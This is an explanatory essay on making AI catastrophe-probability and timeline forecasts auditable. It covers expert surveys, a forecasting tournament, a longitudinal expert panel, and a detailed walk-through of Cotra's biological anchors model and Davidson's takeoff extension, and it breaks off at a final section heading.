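# Making the assumptions behind AI risk and timeline estimates explicit enough to audit

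## What makes an estimate of AI risk open to audit?

Most forecasts about advanced AI estimate when it will arrive or how likely it is to end in disaster. A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a defined level of capability. One such level is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and forecasts, reports that its forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for reaching this level from late 2029 to mid-2028. A catastrophe probability, called "p(doom)" in public debate, is the chance that AI causes a very bad outcome, such as human extinction. The two estimates are linked because when very capable systems arrive determines how long people have to make them safe.

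In a 2023 review of work on AI timelines, the research group Epoch AI separated quantitative models from judgment-based forecasts, and that division still holds. An explicit model is a written calculation that turns stated inputs into an estimate and that another person can rerun. Examples include Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which starts from the computing power of the brain, and the timeline model behind the *AI 2027* scenario. A holistic judgment is a probability or date given without a stated calculation. An audit here means an outsider's attempt to find, test and dispute the assumptions an estimate depends on.

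Funders, legislators and regulators all use such estimates. Luke Muehlhauser's 2017 guide for the Open Philanthropy Project, *Reasoning Transparency*, describes one of them (at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years) as a key premise in the foundation's case for making AI risk a priority. The AI Futures Project records that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not define those methods. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

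### The same number for different reasons

The figure of 10% comes up often in estimates of AI risk. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, has called 10% "not unreasonable", but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford (2026) quotes both in *The problem with P(doom)*. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a survey question and got a median answer of 10.0%.

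These figures do not all describe the same event. Hubinger's is for everyone dying by a deadline, while Kauk's question covers extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and sets no deadline. One person's estimate can also change as others repeat it. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sees a 10–25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives his estimate as 25% for human extinction within the next few decades.

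Agreement on a number is weak evidence too, unless the people or systems that gave it reached it independently. The middle 90% of estimates from Kauk's language models ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, while the middle 90% from 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk thinks the models were probably echoing what humans have written, including published polls, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. So the models' narrow range may reflect very little independent reasoning.

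An auditor needs to see the steps behind an estimate, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 10%. Ana gives only the number, so a critic can only say that it seems high. Ben multiplies two figures to get his: a 50% chance that developers build AI capable of overpowering human institutions by then, and a 20% chance that such AI, once built, causes a catastrophe. A critic who thinks the second figure should be 5% can substitute it and get 2.5%.

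Chloe also says 10%, but as 12.5% × 80%. She doubts that anyone will build such AI by 2050 but thinks disaster is likely if they do. Ana could hold either Ben's view or Chloe's. If somebody builds it, Ben's estimate will rise to 20% and Chloe's to 80%. Until then, the two would give the same answer on every survey, though they probably disagree about what to do.

Ben's 50% and 20% are parameters: numbers fed into a model. A structural assumption is a choice about the form of the model, and Ben has made one without mentioning it. The full calculation is

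P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(catastrophe if built) + P(not built) × P(catastrophe if not built)

and Ben dropped the second half, which amounts to setting it at zero. If weaker AI carries a 4% chance of catastrophe, say by helping someone engineer a pandemic, the missing half adds 0.5 × 0.04, or two percentage points, and the total is 12%. A critic could argue with Ben's two stated numbers all day and never come across this.

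### Two standard tools

Monte Carlo simulation means running a model many times with inputs drawn at random from stated distributions. Suppose Ben is unsure of his estimates. He thinks the probability of the first step is equally likely to be any value from 30% to 70%, and that of the second is equally likely to be 1%, 10% or 49%, which still averages 20%. A computer draws one value for each step, multiplies them and repeats this ten thousand times. The average result is still about 10%, but a third of the runs come out below 1%, a third between 3% and 7%, and a third between about 15% and 34%. The median is 5%. Risk modellers use the same procedure on much larger calculations. In one method that Jackson and colleagues describe, analysts fit a distribution to experts' estimates for each step of a cyberattack scenario, then run the simulation to get a range for expected annual damage.

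Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input or a structural choice changes. If Ben's second step stays at 20% and the first rises from 30% to 70%, his estimate rises from 6% to 14%. If the first stays at 50% and the second rises from 1% to 49%, the estimate rises from 0.5% to 24.5%. An auditor with limited time should therefore examine the second step. Changing one input at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination, so *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) recommends varying everything uncertain at once, including the mathematical relationships and the boundary conditions. This is hard because someone must first notice that a relationship was a choice.

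### Where structural assumptions hide

Modellers usually state a parameter explicitly and give it a number. They make structural choices before they estimate anything, and Jackson and colleagues warn that these choices are difficult to revisit afterwards. Six places where assumptions can go unstated matter most for AI forecasts.

A familiar assumption in timeline work is the shape of a curve. Many forecasters extrapolate the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that people strongly disagree about whether this trend is superexponential, with each doubling coming faster than the last, and that the disagreement can lead to "vastly different predictions". As an illustration, ten doublings at four months each take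 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all ten take about 26 months. After three doublings the two curves are only about five weeks apart, so a short run of noisy data will not show which one is right.

An auditor can also look for quantities that the modeller fixes at a single value. In a November 2026 forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates AI's "research taste", roughly its skill at choosing experiments. The result is either July or September 2027, depending on whether the forecast accounts for uncertainty in the parameters. Two months is a small difference, but in Ben's case, fixing the second step at 20% would have erased the third of runs that came out below 1%.

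Modellers also tend to treat steps as independent. If an attack needs two steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that both succeed is 25% if they are independent. If both depend on the same skill, so that an AI able to do the first can always do the second, the chance is 50%. Jackson and colleagues find that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it, although an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modellers have a practical reason to assume independence, because the number of pairs that might be related grows quickly, from ten with five parameters to forty-five with ten.

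What a model leaves out also affects its estimate. A risk model that covers only a handful of scenarios gives something closer to a lower bound on the total risk, and experts at the workshop on which Jackson and colleagues draw thought many current methods do this. Omissions can also shift the dates in timeline models. Several of the simple extrapolations in the November forecast give later dates than they otherwise would because they ignore how much AI itself would speed up AI research.

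An estimate of AI risk depends heavily on how the outcome is defined. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, agreed with the 96% but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. "Doom" is defined even more loosely. Scribner notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

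Last, a forecast may hold only under a condition, which headlines tend to omit. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". It is uncertain whether that condition will hold. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing their reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, to improve safety. To work out the overall probability of such an AI arriving in 2027, a reader also needs the chance of a substantial slowdown and the chance that the AI would arrive that year despite one.

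### Transparent, reproducible, well supported, accurate

People often confuse four properties of an estimate, although it can have any one of them without the others. An estimate is transparent if a reader can see how its author reached it, reproducible if someone else following the same procedure gets the same number, well supported if good evidence supports its inputs and structure, and accurate if it matches what happens.

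An estimate can be transparent without being well supported. In an earlier report on insomnia, Muehlhauser guessed that a better way of measuring sleep might cost $2 million to $20 million to develop. He told readers that such figures came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by an order of magnitude. That disclosure kept the estimate from being misleading, but its basis is still too weak for planning a budget.

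Kauk's 10% is reproducible. The models' answers had a reliability of 0.85 when averaged over five runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but only 0.54 for a single run. The procedure is also transparent, because the prompts, raw replies and code are public. But rerunning it doesn't show how any model arrived at its number, and a short explanation attached to an answer is not a calculation that produces it. Human forecasters can leave a similar gap at the last step. They may publish a forecasting model that anyone can rerun, then give as their headline an all-things-considered forecast, which is the model's output adjusted by their judgment for what it leaves out.

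An elaborate model can make its assumptions seem better supported than they are. Workshop participants doubted that extra detail was worth adding when data were sparse, since it can give a false sense of accuracy and make the results hypersensitive to poorly grounded assumptions. For example, Ben could split his two steps into twenty without learning anything new.

A recent and candid example of checking accuracy comes from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters had published the parameter distributions of their model. In August 2026 even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more. The group then calculated that estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, implied a factor of 1.7 at Anthropic. Although METR's figures are rough, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues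 concluded that their model had been wrong and looked for the faulty part, but reached no firm answer. They could do this because the model had separate parts to check, which Ana's number would not have offered if it had proved wrong.

None of this makes Ben a better forecaster than Ana, who may have better judgment. Nobody can find out which of them estimates catastrophes better by waiting, because the catastrophes have not happened and the purpose of estimating their risk is to prevent them. An accurate forecast can also answer the wrong question. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not seriously consider whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles.

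### Reasoning transparency

Muehlhauser's guide is an early account of what authors should disclose so that others can audit their work. It is meant to help readers answer the question "How should I update my view in response to this?" Muehlhauser advises authors to open with a summary linked to the fuller arguments, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and state their confidence in each major claim and the support for it. That support might be a careful examination of studies the author is qualified to assess, a quick skim, expert opinion the author cannot easily judge, or a vague impression. Two claims held with 70% confidence may have very different support, and a reader should treat them differently. The guide also recommends publishing data and code where possible. The charity evaluator GiveWell put 125 endnotes into a single review, but Muehlhauser thinks that level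 of effort isn't worthwhile for most analysts.

The standard applies to holistic judgments as well as models. In a report on which animals are conscious, Muehlhauser included a table that scored species on four factors, alongside a probability of consciousness for each species. Muehlhauser explains in the report that the probabilities came from intuition, and that the table was filled in afterwards, on reflection about what seemed to have driven the intuition. Without that explanation, a reader would naturally assume that the probabilities were calculated from the scores. When an author cannot set out the reasoning at all, because it rests on years of reading and private conversations, the guide advises saying so.

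Narayanan and Kapoor set a higher standard for forecasts used in public policy. A government that restricts what people may do because of a forecast has to justify the restriction to them, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster. A forecaster who honestly says they cannot summarise their reasons meets Muehlhauser's standard but not this one. Cotra asks outside evaluators of AI companies to publish as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions, so that other scientists can assess the risk without having to trust the evaluators' judgment.

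## What can and cannot be checked in a holistic judgment?

Ana gave only a number, so she left no calculation to inspect. A reviewer can still learn something by asking her the same question in different words, having her argue with someone who disagrees, or asking her again a year later. Researchers have tried all three with large groups of AI specialists and forecasters.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

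*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in autumn 2023. The 2,778 respondents, about 15% of those contacted, had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. For questions about dates, each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The combined forecast therefore depends on an explicit assumption about the shape of the curves as well as on the respondents' holistic judgments.

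One group of respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to take over every occupation. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the 2016 and 2022 surveys also showed a gap of more than sixty years.

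Grace and colleagues do not know why the two groups' answers differ. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the main question, the second group had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some respondents may also have pictured companies replacing their staff, although both groups were told to consider only what was feasible. The published answers cannot show which explanation is right; that would take a new survey that changed one of these features at a time.

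A second difference in wording affected every question about dates. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and the other half gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. On the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away with the first method and 17 years away with the second. The headline date of 2047 comes from giving the two methods equal weight, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know whether either is more accurate.

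The survey also included three versions of a question about extinction. One asked about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI advances, and the median answer was 5%. Kauk later put this version to language models. A separate group was asked about the same outcome caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Naming a mechanism may make a disaster easier to imagine. The contradiction is milder than it looks, because people favour round numbers and a small shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%. The third version added "within the next 100 years" to the first, and its median was also 5%.

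### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Survey respondents answer alone and usually quickly. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people think, write and argue from June to October 2022. Some were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers, and the rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on short-term geopolitical questions.

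In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes the four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private. They then revised them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that experts and superforecasters had to engage with each other. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, and those whose explanations their teammates found most useful won cash prizes.

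Paying people for accuracy was harder, since nobody can collect on a forecast about extinction in 2100. For dates after 2030 the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predict the answers of other experts and superforecasters and earn more the closer they get. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed measures of this kind for topics that are hard to score objectively. The hope is that the best way to predict a careful crowd is to work out the truth. In the tournament, the best scorers gave lower estimates of AI risk. But Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, points out that superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small community whose members talk to each other a lot, so the score may partly measure how well they know each other.

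In the tournament, extinction from AI meant AI reducing the human population below 5,000. The AI experts' median probability of this by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups almost agreed on the probability of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, at about 0.004%, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Data on past asteroid impacts probably helped them agree.

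Months of argument did little to close the gap on AI. In their first private forecasts, the AI experts gave 6% and the superforecasters 0.5%. The difference fell from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger puts little weight even on this narrowing, because news during those months may have moved people as much as their opponents did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

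Some participants gave more mundane explanations in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), complaining of slow comment threads and teammates who were mostly anonymous usernames. 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The 3% figure comes from 29 AI experts and should not be taken as the view of the field.

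### How low is a low probability?

The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. The researchers then showed the same people a list of unlikely events with their known probabilities and asked again. The median fell by a factor of 600,000, to one in 30 million.

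That doesn't make one in 30 million the better estimate. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant "very unlikely" without a particular number in mind. As of 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment on experts or superforecasters. Its staff expected a smaller effect, since experts already have settled views and superforecasters are used to odds, but even a thousandth of the public's shift would be a factor of 600. Until someone runs that test, readers cannot know how much the 3% and the 0.38% depend on the answer format.

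### What the written reasons reveal

The tournament produced more than five million words of explanation, so its numbers are much easier to examine than a survey's. The teams' summaries, which Hadshar collects, show that people disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, how it could kill everyone, whether governments would regulate it, and whether people would hand it control of critical systems.

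A reader can sometimes tell which estimate an argument applies to. Several teams thought extinction unlikely because a few thousand people in remote places would survive almost anything, and one noted that "it only takes a single uncontacted tribe". That argument hardly bears on whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Consistent with this, the superforecasters thought such a catastrophe more than five times as likely as extinction. Readers concerned with disasters short of extinction can set the argument aside and use the catastrophe estimate.

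However, the explanations don't give weights. A team might list remote tribes, military defences and regulation as reasons for a low estimate without saying how much each one lowered it. If a critic showed that regulation was bound to fail, nobody could work out what the team's estimate should become, whereas Ben's critic could recalculate in seconds. The explanations don't always contain a reason, either. Karger remembers an expert who had based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster who replied that this was just someone else's opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also read the explanations, found no quantitative models behind the forecasts and thought most of the reasoning was speculation anyone might offer.

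### Comparing a forecaster's answers

If forecasters answer several related questions, a reviewer can check whether the answers are consistent. After the tournament, the organisers asked how likely human extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can fully substitute for human labour) had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%. The same people had earlier given 0.225% for extinction caused by AI, without that assumption, so Hadshar reports that their estimate more than quadrupled. But the later question, as quoted in the summary, doesn't specify that AI is the cause. Superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%, so some of the increase may come from the change in the question.

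In another comparison, the institute ran Cotra's biological anchors model with the superforecasters' own forecasts of computing prices, spending and algorithmic progress, but kept Cotra's assumptions about how much computation transformative AI would require. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that this gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly.

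This could be plain inconsistency, but there are also reasonable explanations. The superforecasters never endorsed Cotra's assumptions about computation. The direct question also defined transformative AI by its effects, as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. Affordable computing power does not guarantee that growth, because companies have to adopt the technology and governments have to let them. A superforecaster who expects both companies and governments to cause delays should give an answer well below the model's.

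The best argument for holistic judgment is that it can account for things the model leaves out, including the chance that the model is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who says that the "error-proneness of our first-order assessments" must count in an all-things-considered probability. They agree, and add that no model can estimate the probability that it is itself wrong. Someone has to estimate that by judgment. In this case, judgment cut the estimate by a factor of nine, which is hard to audit because nobody recorded how much of the cut was for slow adoption, for regulation or for distrust of Cotra's model.

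### A panel that keeps answering

The Forecasting Research Institute later set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and has surveyed it regularly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who come from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer. On many questions the panelists give a range as well as a best guess, so the researchers can separate each person's uncertainty from disagreement between people. Uncertainty and disagreement each account for about half of the total variation.

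The experts' professions explain little of the disagreement. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the first results, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between professional groups were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce. To learn why two experts differ, a reader has to turn to their written explanations, which average 92 words.

Readers have already caught one error. The first version of the paper gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. But the experts had predicted what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the description closest to reality. An expert who was certain that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid" and most would choose something slower would also have answered 23. Commenters on an online forum noticed the mismatch by comparing the reported result with the published question,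 which required no access to anyone's reasoning, and the institute corrected it.

The wording also matters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, assuming that most panelists agree before 2100 that it exists. The median probability of such agreement was 80%. If one person held both views, they would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s.

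This survey also repeated a question from nine months earlier about the size of AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. This is some evidence that opinions were stable, but one level is the difference between a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and a "technology of the century", such as electricity.

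### Can an extinction probability justify a policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no available method can justify a probability of extinction from AI well enough for governments to act on it. One method is induction from similar past events. Insurers do this with car accidents, and comparing a different set of drivers might change their estimate by 20%. Forecasters of political crises have to rely on looser comparisons. For AI, people have used animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

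Another method is deduction from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from giant asteroids, though nobody has seen one hit, because they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than the physics of asteroids, and it doesn't address whether AI can be controlled.

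That leaves subjective probability, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times lower. Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting.

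Karger replies that policymakers rely on forecasts anyway and rarely state them. Legislators who hold hearings on AI risk have assumed that it is large enough to matter, and a government that decides against restrictions is also acting on a guess. Writing the guess down as a number lets others see where they disagree, whereas two officials who both call a risk "negligible" may mean one in a thousand and one in a million. AI is also not the only risk without close precedents. Governments have very few cases to learn from when they have to judge the risk that a war turns nuclear.

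These are good reasons to state a number, but they don't supply the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. Karger partly concedes this in Rodriguez and Harris, saying that a policymaker will struggle to rely on a "black box number" and will find an analyst's account of the mechanisms easier to use. The dispute is also narrower than it appears, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept extinction forecasts as academic work and as a possible help to private decision-makers. Narayanan also co-wrote the expert panel's first paper, though most of that panel's questions concern things like electricity use and drug sales, which someone can eventually look up.

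A good track record is little help in judging forecasts of very rare events, so it can't replace an explanation for them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two forecast different events, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the more accurate one scores higher under one common scoring rule. If both answer the same questions, far fewer are needed. A rough calculation gives something like 100,000 questions, about 1,000 of them on events with a true probability below 1%, whereas the whole tournament had 172 questions.

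Shorter-term results have not shown whom to trust either. On the 38 tournament questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found experts and superforecasters about equally accurate. Karger had expected an unclear result, because people who disagreed sharply about extinction had made similar forecasts for the next few years. Someone who expects AI progress to level off and someone who expects it to explode can make the same correct forecast for next year.

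## What did the biological anchors model assume, and which assumption failed?

An explicit model includes near-term figures as well as a distant date, so reviewers can catch a wrong figure long before that date arrives. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model is a good example. Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built it in 2020 to estimate when somebody could train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Her median estimate was about 2050, and many people adopted it. Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* cites a survey in which the model was the second most common source for people's AI timelines, after their own reasoning.

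The blogger Scott Alexander looked back at the model in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then its forecast date seemed about twenty years too late, although many of its premises had held up. Alexander mainly blames one input, the speed at which algorithms improve, and most of the evidence supports this. But Cotra also capped that input, which would have hidden much of the error from anyone who tested it, and her estimate of the computation required may have been too high.

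### How much computation would it take?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The largest training runs around 2020 used about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would need, so she made six estimates, each starting from a quantity in biology, and gave each a probability of being roughly right.

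| Anchor | Starting point | Median FLOP needed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | A roughly brain-sized model that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A model with as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | The brain-sized model, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
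| Long-horizon neural network | The brain-sized model, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

The neural-network anchors carry 65% of the probability and share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she raised it to 10¹⁶ because she thought the algorithms of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than evolution's. P is the number of adjustable values in the model, about 3 × 10¹⁴ for a typical network of that size. K × P^α is the number of data points needed to train it, where K is a constant. Cotra set α at about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many adjustable values needs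 about six times as much data. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah calculates the requirement as roughly 10¹³ data points.

H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience a model needs before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback about once a second, while one learning to run research projects might have to work for months before getting any. H is different from the time horizon that forecasters extrapolate. Multiplying the other terms gives 10²⁹ × H. Cotra's figures centre on about 10³⁰ × H, probably because she combined whole distributions where Shah multiplied medians. She called H her biggest source of uncertainty and considered values from one second to 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, which changes the answer by up to a factor of a billion.

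The evolution anchor uses cruder arithmetic. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm, which performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, their brains performed 10⁴¹ FLOP in total. The lifetime anchor starts with one brain performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Because machines need far more data than children do, Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, a factor she says she chose "somewhat arbitrarily".

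Cotra then ruled out compute requirements below 10²³ FLOP for every anchor and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million, and she reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, which raised their medians. She also assumed that if the true requirement was above the evolution anchor, nobody would build transformative AI this century. The model therefore can't give a probability above 90% for any year before 2100, whatever the other inputs are.

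### From computation to dates

Three more inputs turn these amounts into dates. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of between two and five orders of magnitude. For the medium-horizon anchor, the requirement halved every two years and could fall at most a thousandfold by 2100.

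In the model's projection for 2050, for example, spending has reached its limit, which is roughly $500 billion if the American economy has grown by 3% a year. A dollar buys about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousand times what Cotra expected for 2025, so a developer can afford about 2 × 10³² FLOP. Better algorithms have cut the medium-horizon anchor by a factor of several hundred, from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to around 10³². A little over half of that anchor's distribution is therefore affordable.

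Cotra did this for every anchor, multiplied the affordable share by the anchor's probability and added the results. The total for 2050 was about 46%, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Repeating the calculation for every year produces the timeline forecast, which Alexander's earlier review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), gives as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

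Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody could afford the training run. Transformative AI could come later if developers lacked data or governments intervened, or sooner if someone found a cheaper way to build it. Cotra guessed that such considerations roughly cancelled out and rounded her median to 2050. She thought a reasonable person could choose inputs that put the median anywhere from 2040 to 2080.

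### Davidson adds a feedback loop

In Cotra's model, the growth rates don't depend on what AI can do. But an AI that can do some of the work of designing chips and algorithms should speed up the development of its successors. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, included this effect in a model he published as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*.

Davidson's main new parameter is the gap between an AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and one that can do them all. His best guess was that the second takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. As AI crosses this gap, it does more of the research that improves chips and algorithms, which brings the next tasks within reach sooner. For algorithms, the model assumes that each doubling of research input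 yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. It also assumes that investment jumps once companies and governments realise how much money is at stake.

In Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected AI to go from 20% of jobs to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander says the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. But the loop has little effect until AI can do a substantial share of research, and how soon that happens depends on ordinary growth in computation and improvements in algorithms. Davidson's estimate of algorithmic progress was about as low as Cotra's.

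### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

A one-line formula captures most of this. If an algorithm halves the computation needed, that is worth as much as a doubling of the computation available, so a single growth rate can cover both. Then

years = (log₁₀ of compute required − log₁₀ of compute available) ÷ yearly growth in orders of magnitude

If effective compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it must grow by 12 orders of magnitude to reach 10³⁵ FLOP, slightly above the medium-horizon anchor. If it grows 3.6 times a year, it gains log₁₀ 3.6 = 0.556 orders of magnitude a year and reaches 10³⁵ in 12 ÷ 0.556 = 21.6 years, in the early 2040s. If it grows 10.7 times a year, it gains 1.03 orders a year and gets there in 11.7 years, in the early 2030s.

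If the anchor was too low by a factor of ten, the gap is really 13 orders of magnitude, and closing it takes 1.8 years longer at the slower rate and one year longer at the faster. A threefold error in yearly growth changes the estimate much more, by ten years, because growth compounds. Algorithms that improve by a factor of 1.3 a year are 14 times better after a decade, compared with 59,000 times better if they improve by a factor of 3.

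A large enough error in the anchors would still change the forecast. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 23 years of growth to cover at the slower rate. This gap doesn't show in Cotra's average because the extremes offset each other. Alexander notes that removing every anchor except the medium-horizon one barely changes the forecast.

### Measuring what happened

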